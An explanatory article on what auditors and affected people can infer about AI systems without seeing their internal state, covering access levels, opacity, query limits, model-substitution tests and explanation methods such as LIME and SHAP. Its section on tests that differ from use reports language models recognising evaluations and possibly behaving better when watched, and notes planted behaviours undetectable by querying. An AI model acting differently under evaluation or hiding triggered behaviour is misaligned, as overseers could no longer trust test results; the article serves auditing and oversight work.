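# What people can and cannot infer about an AI system without access to its internal state

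## What people outside an AI system can see

An AI system turns an input, such as a question or an application form, into an output, such as an answer or a score. Engineers who build a system by machine learning run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data, rather than writing the rules by hand. The weights and the intermediate values that the system computes for each input make up its internal state. Most people who use an AI system, judge its work or live with its decisions never see this state. They see the output, sometimes with an explanation, and have to infer anything else from those. How much they can infer is a question for computer science, philosophy and law.

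One example is a bank's loan model, a neural network that the bank's engineers trained on past loans. It takes in about forty facts about an applicant and estimates the probability that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate is above 8%, and it has just refused one applicant. The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and decides what others may see of it. An auditor is anyone outside the bank who tests the system on behalf of others.

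| Party | What this party has | What this party lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own form, the refusal, a letter with a stock phrase about her debts | Other people's cases, and any way to try out a different form |
| Loan officer | The file, the decision, a printed list of factors, many earlier cases, an impression from the interview | The weights and the cut-off |
| Outside auditor | Decisions on as many invented applications as the bank allows, perhaps some documents | Usually the weights and the training data |
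| Bank's engineers | Weights, code, training data, logs | A readable account of why these numbers led to this refusal |

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the person affected by a system's output often cannot know how the system reached it, and with machine learning, the users and programmers may not know either. If a bank bought its model from a supplier, the bank's own engineers may know no more about how it works than an outside auditor does.

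### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that AI companies can give outside evaluators by how much of the internal state it lets them see.

Someone with black-box access to a system can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. The applicant has much less access than that, since she sent one input and got one answer. Charnock and colleagues include a language model's written reasoning in black-box access when the company shows it, because it is text the model produces.

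Grey-box access adds some internal signals. For a language model, these might be the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and for the loan model, the estimate behind each yes or no. If the bank refuses two people, an auditor with the estimates can see that one stood at 8.1% and the other at 40%, rather than only that both were refused. Charnock and colleagues also count some fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning further training of the model on the evaluator's own data.

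White-box access is full access to a model's weights and intermediate computations. It includes gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each internal number changes.

Access to documents and training data is separate from access to the model itself, and an auditor can have plenty of one and little of the other. The training data might show that the bank's officers had rarely lent to people from one district, which would be hard to learn from the weights. Nor could an auditor learn from the weights that a clerk overrides the model on Fridays. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that companies could disclose: training data, the configuration in which the model runs, internal test results, and safety measures. They also treat time as a limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations,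 while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and researchers dispute whether that is enough for an audit.

### Why the internal state stays out of reach

In a 2016 essay on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles that people tend to confuse: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how these models compute and how people reason.

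The bank may choose secrecy because it fears that competitors will copy its model or that applicants will learn to game it. The fear of copying has some basis even for modest disclosures. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use a language model's word probabilities to reverse-engineer details such as its size. But an operator may also have motives it is less willing to admit. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that gaming by the people a system judges is only one strategic concern, and that opaque systems can mask errors and obscure discrimination. A bank whose model makes embarrassing mistakes benefits from secrecy even if no one would game the model.

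If the bank disclosed the model's weights, they would no longer be secret, but the applicant would understand little more than before, because she would have only a very long list of numbers. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) makes this point by asking how it would help a student who uses ChatGPT for homework to know what makes neuron 2142 activate. The student lacks the skill to interpret that information. An expert could interpret it for him, provided that experts know how.

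People outside an AI system often know only part of how it works, or none of it. Philosophers of science described this problem before the current generation of AI. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) discusses simulations in which a computer runs through more steps than any person or group could follow. It calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Ordinary opacity covers both an applicant who lacks the file and an officer who lacks the mathematics. Either of them can overcome it by learning more, which is not possible with essential opacity.

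Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that the definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant. A simulation described in a few large steps no longer counts as opaque, because a scientist can know the result of each step. If the same simulation is described as billions of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

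This fits the bank's engineers better. They can print every multiplication behind the refusal and check any of them on a calculator, and still have no idea why this applicant came out above 8%. On Beisbart's account, their difficulty is a matter of degree, and research on interpreting networks could reduce it. It is an open question whether some of it would remain however far that research progressed. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases of opacity in machine learning do not come from the observer's limitations.

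### When the evidence leaves a question open

Suppose the auditor has only the bank's record of past decisions and wants to know whether the applicant was refused because of her debts. Either of two simple rules could have produced the record. One, the debt rule, is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of yearly income. The other, the address rule, is to refuse anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years.

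| Case | Debt as share of income | Years at address | Debt rule | Address rule | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6 | approve | approve | approved |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | refuse | refuse | refused |
| 3 | 30% | 4 | approve | approve | approved |
| 4 | 48% | 1 | refuse | refuse | refused |
| 5 | 38% | 9 | approve | approve | approved |
| The applicant | 52% | 1 | refuse | refuse | refused |

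The debt rule and the address rule both fit every case. A million more cases would not show which one the system uses if heavy debt and a recent move always went together in them. The difference matters to the applicant, who should pay off her loans under the debt rule but stay at her address for another year under the address rule.

A property of a system is identifiable from a kind of evidence if any two systems that differ in the property would also differ in that evidence. Whether debt matters is not identifiable from the record, because the two rules differ on this but produce the same record.

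With black-box access, the auditor can learn more by resubmitting the applicant's form with one change, debts of 35% instead of 52%. If the bank now approves, debt matters, because nothing else changed. If the bank refuses, the auditor can reject the debt rule, but debt could still matter. A third rule, which refuses people who have moved recently *and* owe more than 30%, also fits the whole record and would also refuse the altered form. The auditor could test for this rule by trying 25%.

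Some differences between systems can't be detected by any query. A program that refuses a loan when debt exceeds 40% of income gives the same answer to every possible application as one that refuses when income is less than two and a half times debt. Only someone who reads the program can tell which of the two the bank runs, though the difference doesn't affect the applicant. So before asking whether the evidence is sufficient, we have to specify which property we want to infer and which alternative systems are worth considering.

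### What people want to do with an output

Muralidharan and Savulescu list goals that people commonly attach to algorithmic transparency, including fair procedure, trustworthiness, and the chance to contest a decision or plan around it. In daily use, these goals amount to verifying an output, comparing it with another judgement, or reusing it in a new case. Knowledge that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

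Verifying the refusal means checking whether the applicant would have failed to repay. The bank will never find out, because it did not lend her the money. It can check whether borrowers with a 5% estimate default about 5% of the time, which doesn't require access to the system's internal state. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends this approach as computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its output even if no one traces the functions and values that produced it. The approach is weak when the bank applies the track record to this applicant, because it has no such record for the people it turned away.

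Users who know the subject well enough can check the content of other outputs directly. Ehsan and Riedl describe a ChatGPT summary of one of their own papers. They easily spotted the invented author names, but the first author nearly missed that the summary gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two.

To compare their own judgment with a model's, people need to know which facts the model was given. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant is a good risk and the model disagrees. If the officer has seen a signed contract for a better job, and the application form had no box for it, the disagreement is not evidence that the model weighs the facts badly. Ehsan and Riedl imagine a software seller who follows an AI tool's price recommendation, which comes with the main factors behind it, and loses the client. Information from outside the model would have helped him, namely that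 more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's prices and that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

Reuse is the most demanding in one respect, because it requires knowing how the decision would differ if the facts did. The applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, and the officer wants to advise the next person with a similar file. The debt rule and the address rule give different answers here, and the applicant and the officer could not learn which is right even from a perfect record of correct decisions.

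### The objection that human minds are opaque too

Human decision-makers, such as loan officers, also have internal states that nobody can inspect. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue from such cases that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. They quote a researcher who said that human credit checkers rely largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. Officers would not record this as their reason, and many would not be aware of it. Similar concerns apply to judges. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and a review of the psychological research found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

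In experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had rejected, as if it were their choice, and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that practical reasons, a few sentences on the deciding factors, are enough when people explain their decisions, and that machines should not have to offer more. For example, someone explaining why Mary stayed in on Saturday would say that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. The equivalent for an algorithm might be a note telling a driver that she would have had the cheapest insurance if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. They want standards to rise with the stakes of a decision, whether a person or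 a machine makes it. They allow for stricter rules on machines if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

People may resist algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, an explanation Young (2022) attributes to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) goes further and calls judges the black boxes, since a risk score can be a simple public formula. That is a fair point about simple formulas, but it doesn't apply to the bank's neural network.

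Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed. In the language of practical reasons, the plane's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That account leaves out the crucial fault, which was that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Investigators needed the design and could get it, whereas nobody can yet produce the equivalent for a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks have no practical reasons behind their outputs. An image classifier may base its output on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. A second program can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can confirm that the approximation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output.

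The two sides partly have different readers in mind. A sentence or two may be all the applicant can use, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that a detailed description of the model's inner workings would not help her. But "with debts of 35% we would have approved you" is a claim about the model, and someone has to be able to check it.

Giving a reason can also affect a person's later decisions. If an officer blames a refusal on a short work history, then approves someone with a shorter one, colleagues will object. Some philosophers of self-knowledge think that giving a reason is partly a commitment that people then try to live up to. In follow-up trials, participants in the face experiments tended to stick with the face they had been tricked into defending. When a program attaches explanations to a separate model's outputs, the explanations have no such effect on the model's later outputs.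 Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) raise a moral objection instead in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, arguing that decision-makers owe the people they decide about a certain kind of consideration and that automated systems sometimes violate that duty.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives the reply most relevant to inference. Hill grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that this doesn't settle the matter because what is hidden differs. What is hidden in people is stable and much the same from one person to the next, and long experience has shown roughly what behavior it produces. AI systems change fast and come from different data and different goals, so they may, for instance, discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill applies the same standard to people, and would be just as wary of a new kind of human who varied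 that much.

A system's decision rule is identifiable from its answers only if observers can rule out the other rules that would produce the same answers. Someone who questions a loan officer can dismiss most conceivable rules before the first answer, because they are human and have met many other people. A neural network that a bank uses to assess loans might rely on the file format of applicants' scanned payslips, and an auditor who never thinks of file formats will not test for their effect.

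## What questions and answers alone can establish

An auditor who sends the bank's model an application learns what the model does with that application. To infer what it would do with any other, the auditor has to assume something about the model, for example that one more dollar of income makes little difference or that the file format of a payslip doesn't matter.

### Counting the rules that still fit

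If the bank's form had ten yes/no boxes instead of about forty facts, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to complete it. A decision rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. After the auditor submits ten different completed forms and sees the decisions, 2¹⁰¹⁴ rules still fit. For any completed form the auditor has not tried, exactly half of those rules give "approve" and half give "refuse". The same is true after 1,023 queries, when only one form is left. Without an assumption about the rule, the decisions on some forms therefore carry no information about the others.

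Now suppose the auditor knows that the rule depends on a single box. There are 20 such rules, because there are ten boxes and the bank could approve either the people who tick the box or the people who leave it blank. The first query eliminates the exact opposite of the real rule. Each of the other 18 wrong rules agrees with the real rule on half of all forms, so it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of agreeing on ten random ones. After ten random queries, an average of 18/1,024, or about 0.02, wrong rules remain. An auditor who picks the forms carefully needs only five. A form with every box ticked shows whether ticking the box leads to approval or rejection, and four more forms are enough to identify which of the ten boxes matters.

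The auditor needs more queries under a slightly weaker assumption, which also allows rules that combine two boxes. There are then 470 candidates. When the real rule depends on one box, ten random queries now leave about 2.4 wrong rules on average. If the real rule is "approve if box 1 is ticked", the hardest to eliminate are rules like "approve if boxes 1 and 2 are both ticked", which give a different answer on only a quarter of forms. About 26 queries bring the average back down to 0.02.

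The answers can show that an assumption is wrong, but they can't confirm it. Suppose the auditor assumes that a single box determines the decision, while the bank requires both box 1 and box 2. Ten random answers will usually rule out every one-box rule, and the auditor will notice the mistake. About one time in eight, though, some one-box rule fits all ten answers, and the auditor reports the wrong rule with complete confidence.

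### Failures too rare to show up

Auditors often want to know how often a system fails, which is a simpler question than what rule it follows. A random sample can answer it without any assumption about how the system works. If the system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent random trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* such trials show no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

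If an AI system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it answers a million questions a day, that still allows for almost 1,000 bad answers daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, an auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

The bound also requires that the trials be random draws from the cases that matter. If the auditor samples last year's applicants and the bank then starts lending to self-employed people, the 3/*n* figure doesn't cover them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a model that misbehaves only in one kind of situation, which is rare in testing and more common in use. If each test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting that situation and the auditor runs 100 tests, there is a 90% chance that none of them hits it. The paper proves that with so few tests, any method of estimating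 the average harm in use can be off by at least 5/24 of the harm that the situation adds. Auditors who choose each query in light of the earlier answers face a similar limit. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a model can even have planted behaviors that no efficient querying can detect without a secret key.

### Tests that differ from use

Two models can get the same score on a test and still behave differently elsewhere. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on data resembling the training data, and nothing in the procedure determines which one the developer gets. They trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test but diverged on pixelated images or images with altered contrast.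 Models that detect diabetic eye disease diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The debt rule and the address rule are a simple example, since both score 100% on the bank's record. An auditor can tell such models apart by testing them under the new condition, but has to think of that condition first.

A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, which complicates tests of what it tends to do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains that the model may seem more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that its developer will release it only if it looks safe.

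The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of new models before their release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. We can't infer from this figure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it then behaved differently.

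Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Test results need a different correction if the model behaves better in tests than if it only remarks that a scenario is odd and carries on.

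Outside evaluators without such tools are in a weaker position. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness also rose in Chinese models, within a few months, from near zero to not far below the level of US models.

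If a model's behavior depends on whether an input looks like a test, the 3/*n* bound covers only inputs that look like tests. Running more tests of the same kind tightens that bound but doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. To learn that, the auditor would need test inputs that the model can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Finding flaws and cues by querying

Querying can reveal a great deal when a system has few inputs and the auditor knows roughly what to look for. For a blinded experiment in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large trial of stroke patients. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict one of two outcomes, which were death within six months and death or dependency at six months. The four kinds of model ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical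 formula, to neural networks.

Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a factor such as age, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without knowing which ones had planted flaws. It could invent patients and get a model's prediction for each, but it couldn't see the models' weights.

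Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses involved the model with the smallest planted reversal. Astra also wrote a formula to approximate each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions for later patients, compared with 95.9% for formulas fitted by an analyst. But Astra's formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. When Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two of the neural networks, its formulas for them were barely more accurate.

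Its lists of problems were less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the models, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had defined in advance.

| Result of checking a reported problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Present only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

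So most of the failures were real features of the models that a doctor might not care about. Someone still has to sort through them, and 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws also listed at least one problem. A program can make the sorting easier by checking each report with further queries, which requires no new patient data.

The result depends on what Astra knew beforehand. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, which narrowed the candidates much as the one-box assumption did. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds found all 24 flaws. They point out that the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would do with a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about. The planted flaws were also large. The subgroup flaws, for instance, affected 6% to 13% of patients, so almost any broad set of invented patients would include some who were affected.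 A flaw that affected one patient in a million would be much harder to find.

A description of a model can be accurate even if the model is wrong about patients. From the eight models without planted flaws, Astra drew 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of factors.

An auditor testing an image classifier can't list the inputs in advance, because the classifier takes in pixels and could rely on almost any cue in them. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) use words to search for these cues. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to a chosen category. The language model then revises the description based on whether the probability went up or down,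 and the process repeats for up to 1,000 rounds.

One test used Waterbirds, a set of images whose creators pasted birds onto backgrounds chosen to be misleading clues. The search found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for land birds. That alone is weak evidence, since an image generator will tend to draw ducks on water anyway. But Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to find the training images that broke the pattern, and trained a new classifier to do well on those too. It got 88.6% right on the group of images where it did worst, about the same as classifiers trained with methods that use the weights or data to find misleading clues. So the words had identified a real weakness. This second step required the training images, which an outside auditor may not have.

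In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues measured how close the words came to the true names of 30 categories. For one classifier, their method scored 0.64, while a method with access to the weights and a set of images scored 0.77. For a classifier with a different design, their method scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.27. Random words scored 0.03. The search can only find cues that words can describe and a generator can draw, so it would miss the kind of nameless combination of pixel values that Günther and Kasirzadeh worry about.

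Liu and Yang's auditor and the image search both received numerical scores. An auditor of the bank might get only yes-or-no answers, but can still test the model's calibration, or how well its estimates match actual default rates, if the bank lets the auditor choose a cut-off for each case. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to do this with one question per borrower.

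The auditor can study estimates between 5% and 10% without learning any individual estimate. The auditor splits past borrowers at random into two equal groups, then asks whether the estimate is at least 5% for each borrower in one group and at least 10% for each borrower in the other. Subtracting the second group's number of yes answers from the first's gives roughly the number of borrowers in each group whose estimates fall between the two cut-offs. Doing the same subtraction with only the borrowers who got a yes answer and defaulted gives roughly how many of those in-between borrowers failed to repay.

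An auditor who cannot see the estimates needs a much larger sample. Under the guarantees that Plaud and colleagues compare, cutting the average squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many borrowers, rather than the roughly 32 times as many needed when the auditor can see the estimates.

### Checking whether two interfaces serve the same model

It is often easier to tell whether two systems are the same than to work out what either one computes. Customers usually reach a language model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. They get text back and can't see which model wrote it, so a provider could save money by using a cheaper one without telling them.

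*DiFR* (2025) describes two tests for this that compare the API with a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues collect many answers from each and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance, using a measure that compares texts position by position. Zhu and colleagues take one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from the trusted copy. They rank the API's answer among the trusted copy's, using the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the models are the same, the API's answers should fall at every rank equally often.

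*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found deviations from the published weights in a third of the services they audited that offered Llama, a family of models from Meta. The paper offers a cheaper test that needs only one token, a word or piece of a word, per answer. Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and each model produces certain numbers more often than others, so the pattern of its picks can be used to identify it.

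A difference in answers doesn't prove that a provider has cheated. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these settings from a real substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model and gives each answer from the API a score:

*z* = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

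Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model assigns to the text, so an unlikely answer gets a high score. The auditor finds the level of randomness at which the scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer, while answers from a different model still stand out. The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 common settings.

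On 26 services that appeared honest, the test gave a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. In simulations where a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. When the tests by Gao and Zhu were adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, they never detected a 10% substitution in the cases *API-TAIL* compared.

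In one case, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The requests allowed long answers, and the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. When another company served that release, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time with 200 requests. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so customers of a closed model such as GPT-5 cannot use the test.

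Resellers offer closed models in places where official access is expensive or unavailable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through the resellers.

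According to Zhang and colleagues, a drop in accuracy shows that the service differs from the official one, but the cause could be an unreliable connection rather than another model. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is evidence of substitution, but not proof. A pass applies only to the period of the test, because the reseller could switch models the next day.

The same kind of comparison can reveal how a developer modified a model. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, made 100 versions of a small language model by training it further on questions from an internet forum. The training data for half of them included questions about politics. They tried to identify which half a version belonged to by comparing its answers with those of versions whose training they knew. Questions about politics separated the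 two halves better than questions on unrelated topics.

This works because the known versions let the auditor assume that the new model resembles one group or the other, which querying a single model cannot justify. The auditor then needs only enough informative questions to tell which group it resembles. In the simplest case, where the groups differ in one respect, Helm and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing a useless set of questions is at most ρᵐ, plus a term that shrinks as the number of known models grows. Here *m* is the number of random questions and ρ is the share of questions that carry no information about the difference. If 70% of questions are uninformative, ρᵐ is 2.8% for ten questions and 0.08% for twenty.

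Another task was to determine whether a company's chatbot had access to restricted documents. Ten questions drawn from those that Helm and colleagues' method had identified as informative brought the error rate close to zero. But extra questions can't make up for having too few known models to compare with. In a simulation where the auditor had to detect ten separate differences using only 100 known models, the results stayed close to chance however many questions the auditor asked.

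## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

To help a loan officer understand why the bank's model refused someone, software can send the model a thousand altered applications and condense the results into a few lines. The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterward. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as income or debt, a number for its share in the output. The printed list of factors in the officer's file could come from such a method.

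An explanation computed only by querying a model is a summary of the query results. It contains no other information about the model, and different methods leave out different parts of the results.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Even if a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple formula may approximate it well for cases close to the one in question. LIME finds such a formula in five steps:

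1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random parts.
3. Query the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the answers, using only a few of the parts.

If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for copy *z* and π(*z*) is the copy's weight, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimizes the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², with a limit on how many parts *g* may use. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Computing an explanation from 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

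One of the test models sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, so it looked reliable. LIME showed that one of its classifications was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts had the same pattern, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem.

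Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the original input, no linear formula will fit. LIME can at least measure how well its formula matches the model's outputs and report that to the user.

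### SHAP: dividing up the output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of baseline cases, such as past applicants.

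Suppose the bank's model estimates a 12% chance that an applicant will fail to repay, compared with an average of 4%, and that only two features matter, her debts and her time at the address. If the method fixes her debts at their real value and lets her time at the address vary as it does among past applicants, the average estimate is 6%. If it fixes only her time at the address, the average is 5%. Her debts add 2 percentage points when fixed first (from 4% to 6%) and 7 when fixed second (from 5% to 12%). The SHAP value for debt is the average of 2 and 7, or 4.5 points. Her short time at the address adds 1 point when fixed first and 6 when fixed second, so its SHAP value is 3.5. The two values add up to 8 points, the difference between her estimate and the average.

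For any number of features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The term *f*(*S*) is the average output when the method fixes only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

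Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only attributions of this additive kind that have three properties:

- The values and the average output add up to the model's output for the case.
- A feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value doesn't fall.

None of these properties concerns how the output would change if the applicant changed something. The values also don't show how features combine. In the example, debt alone adds 2 points and the recent move alone adds 1, so the other 5 points come from having both. SHAP splits those 5 points equally between the two features, and the officer sees only 4.5 for debt and 3.5 for the move.

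The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since the bank's forty facts already have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about a trillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and fits a linear formula to the model's answers, much like LIME but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate the SHAP values. It usually fills in the facts it hasn't fixed as if they were independent of the others, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

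### Anchors: conditions that are enough

The officer can't tell from a list of numbers which other applicants it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this by explaining an output with a rule. For a model that predicts which loans will go bad, one rule was that the model predicts a bad loan if the applicant's credit score is 649 or lower. Another was that it predicts a good loan if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000.

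The precision of such a rule is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same output from the model as the original case. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if the original case satisfies it and its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage, it keeps the ten most precise candidates and uses its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It returns the anchor with the widest coverage among those it finds.

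This method can distinguish the debt rule from the address rule, which the bank's record could not do. Suppose the bank's model uses the debt rule and refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. To test "less than two years at the address" as an anchor, the program keeps that condition fixed and takes the other facts from random past applicants. Two of the five past applicants in the record had debts above 40%, so the model refuses only two in five of the resulting applications, far too few for an anchor. When the program fixes "debts above 40%" instead, the model refuses every resulting application.

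In a test, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted what a model would do with new cases, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts salaries, students who saw an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68% for students who saw a LIME explanation. But students made predictions for only 43% of cases with the anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, the share of predictions that were right was similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME.

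Anchors are least useful for borderline cases. The salary model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his details changed the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his race, his occupation and an age between 28 and 37, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

### Counterfactual explanations: changes that would be enough

An anchor identifies the facts that were enough for the refusal, but the applicant may care more about what would have been enough for an approval. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some features and the different output the model would have produced if those features had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was denied a loan with an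 income of £30,000 and would have gotten it with £45,000.

A program can find a counterfactual explanation by searching for an altered application that gets the desired output and is as close as possible to the original. It might minimize λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *x* is the original application, *x*′ the altered one, *y*′ the desired output and *d* a measure of distance. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the desired output. The program can do this using only queries to the system, and an auditor who can submit an application can check the result with one query.

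The difficult part is choosing *d*, which requires deciding, for example, whether a year at the same address is a bigger change than paying off $3,000 of debt. Wachter and colleagues don't recommend a general measure, but suggest giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account which facts those people can change. They also note that real changes often happen together. An applicant who gets a higher income by changing careers may no longer have ten years with the same employer, which may also affect the model's output.

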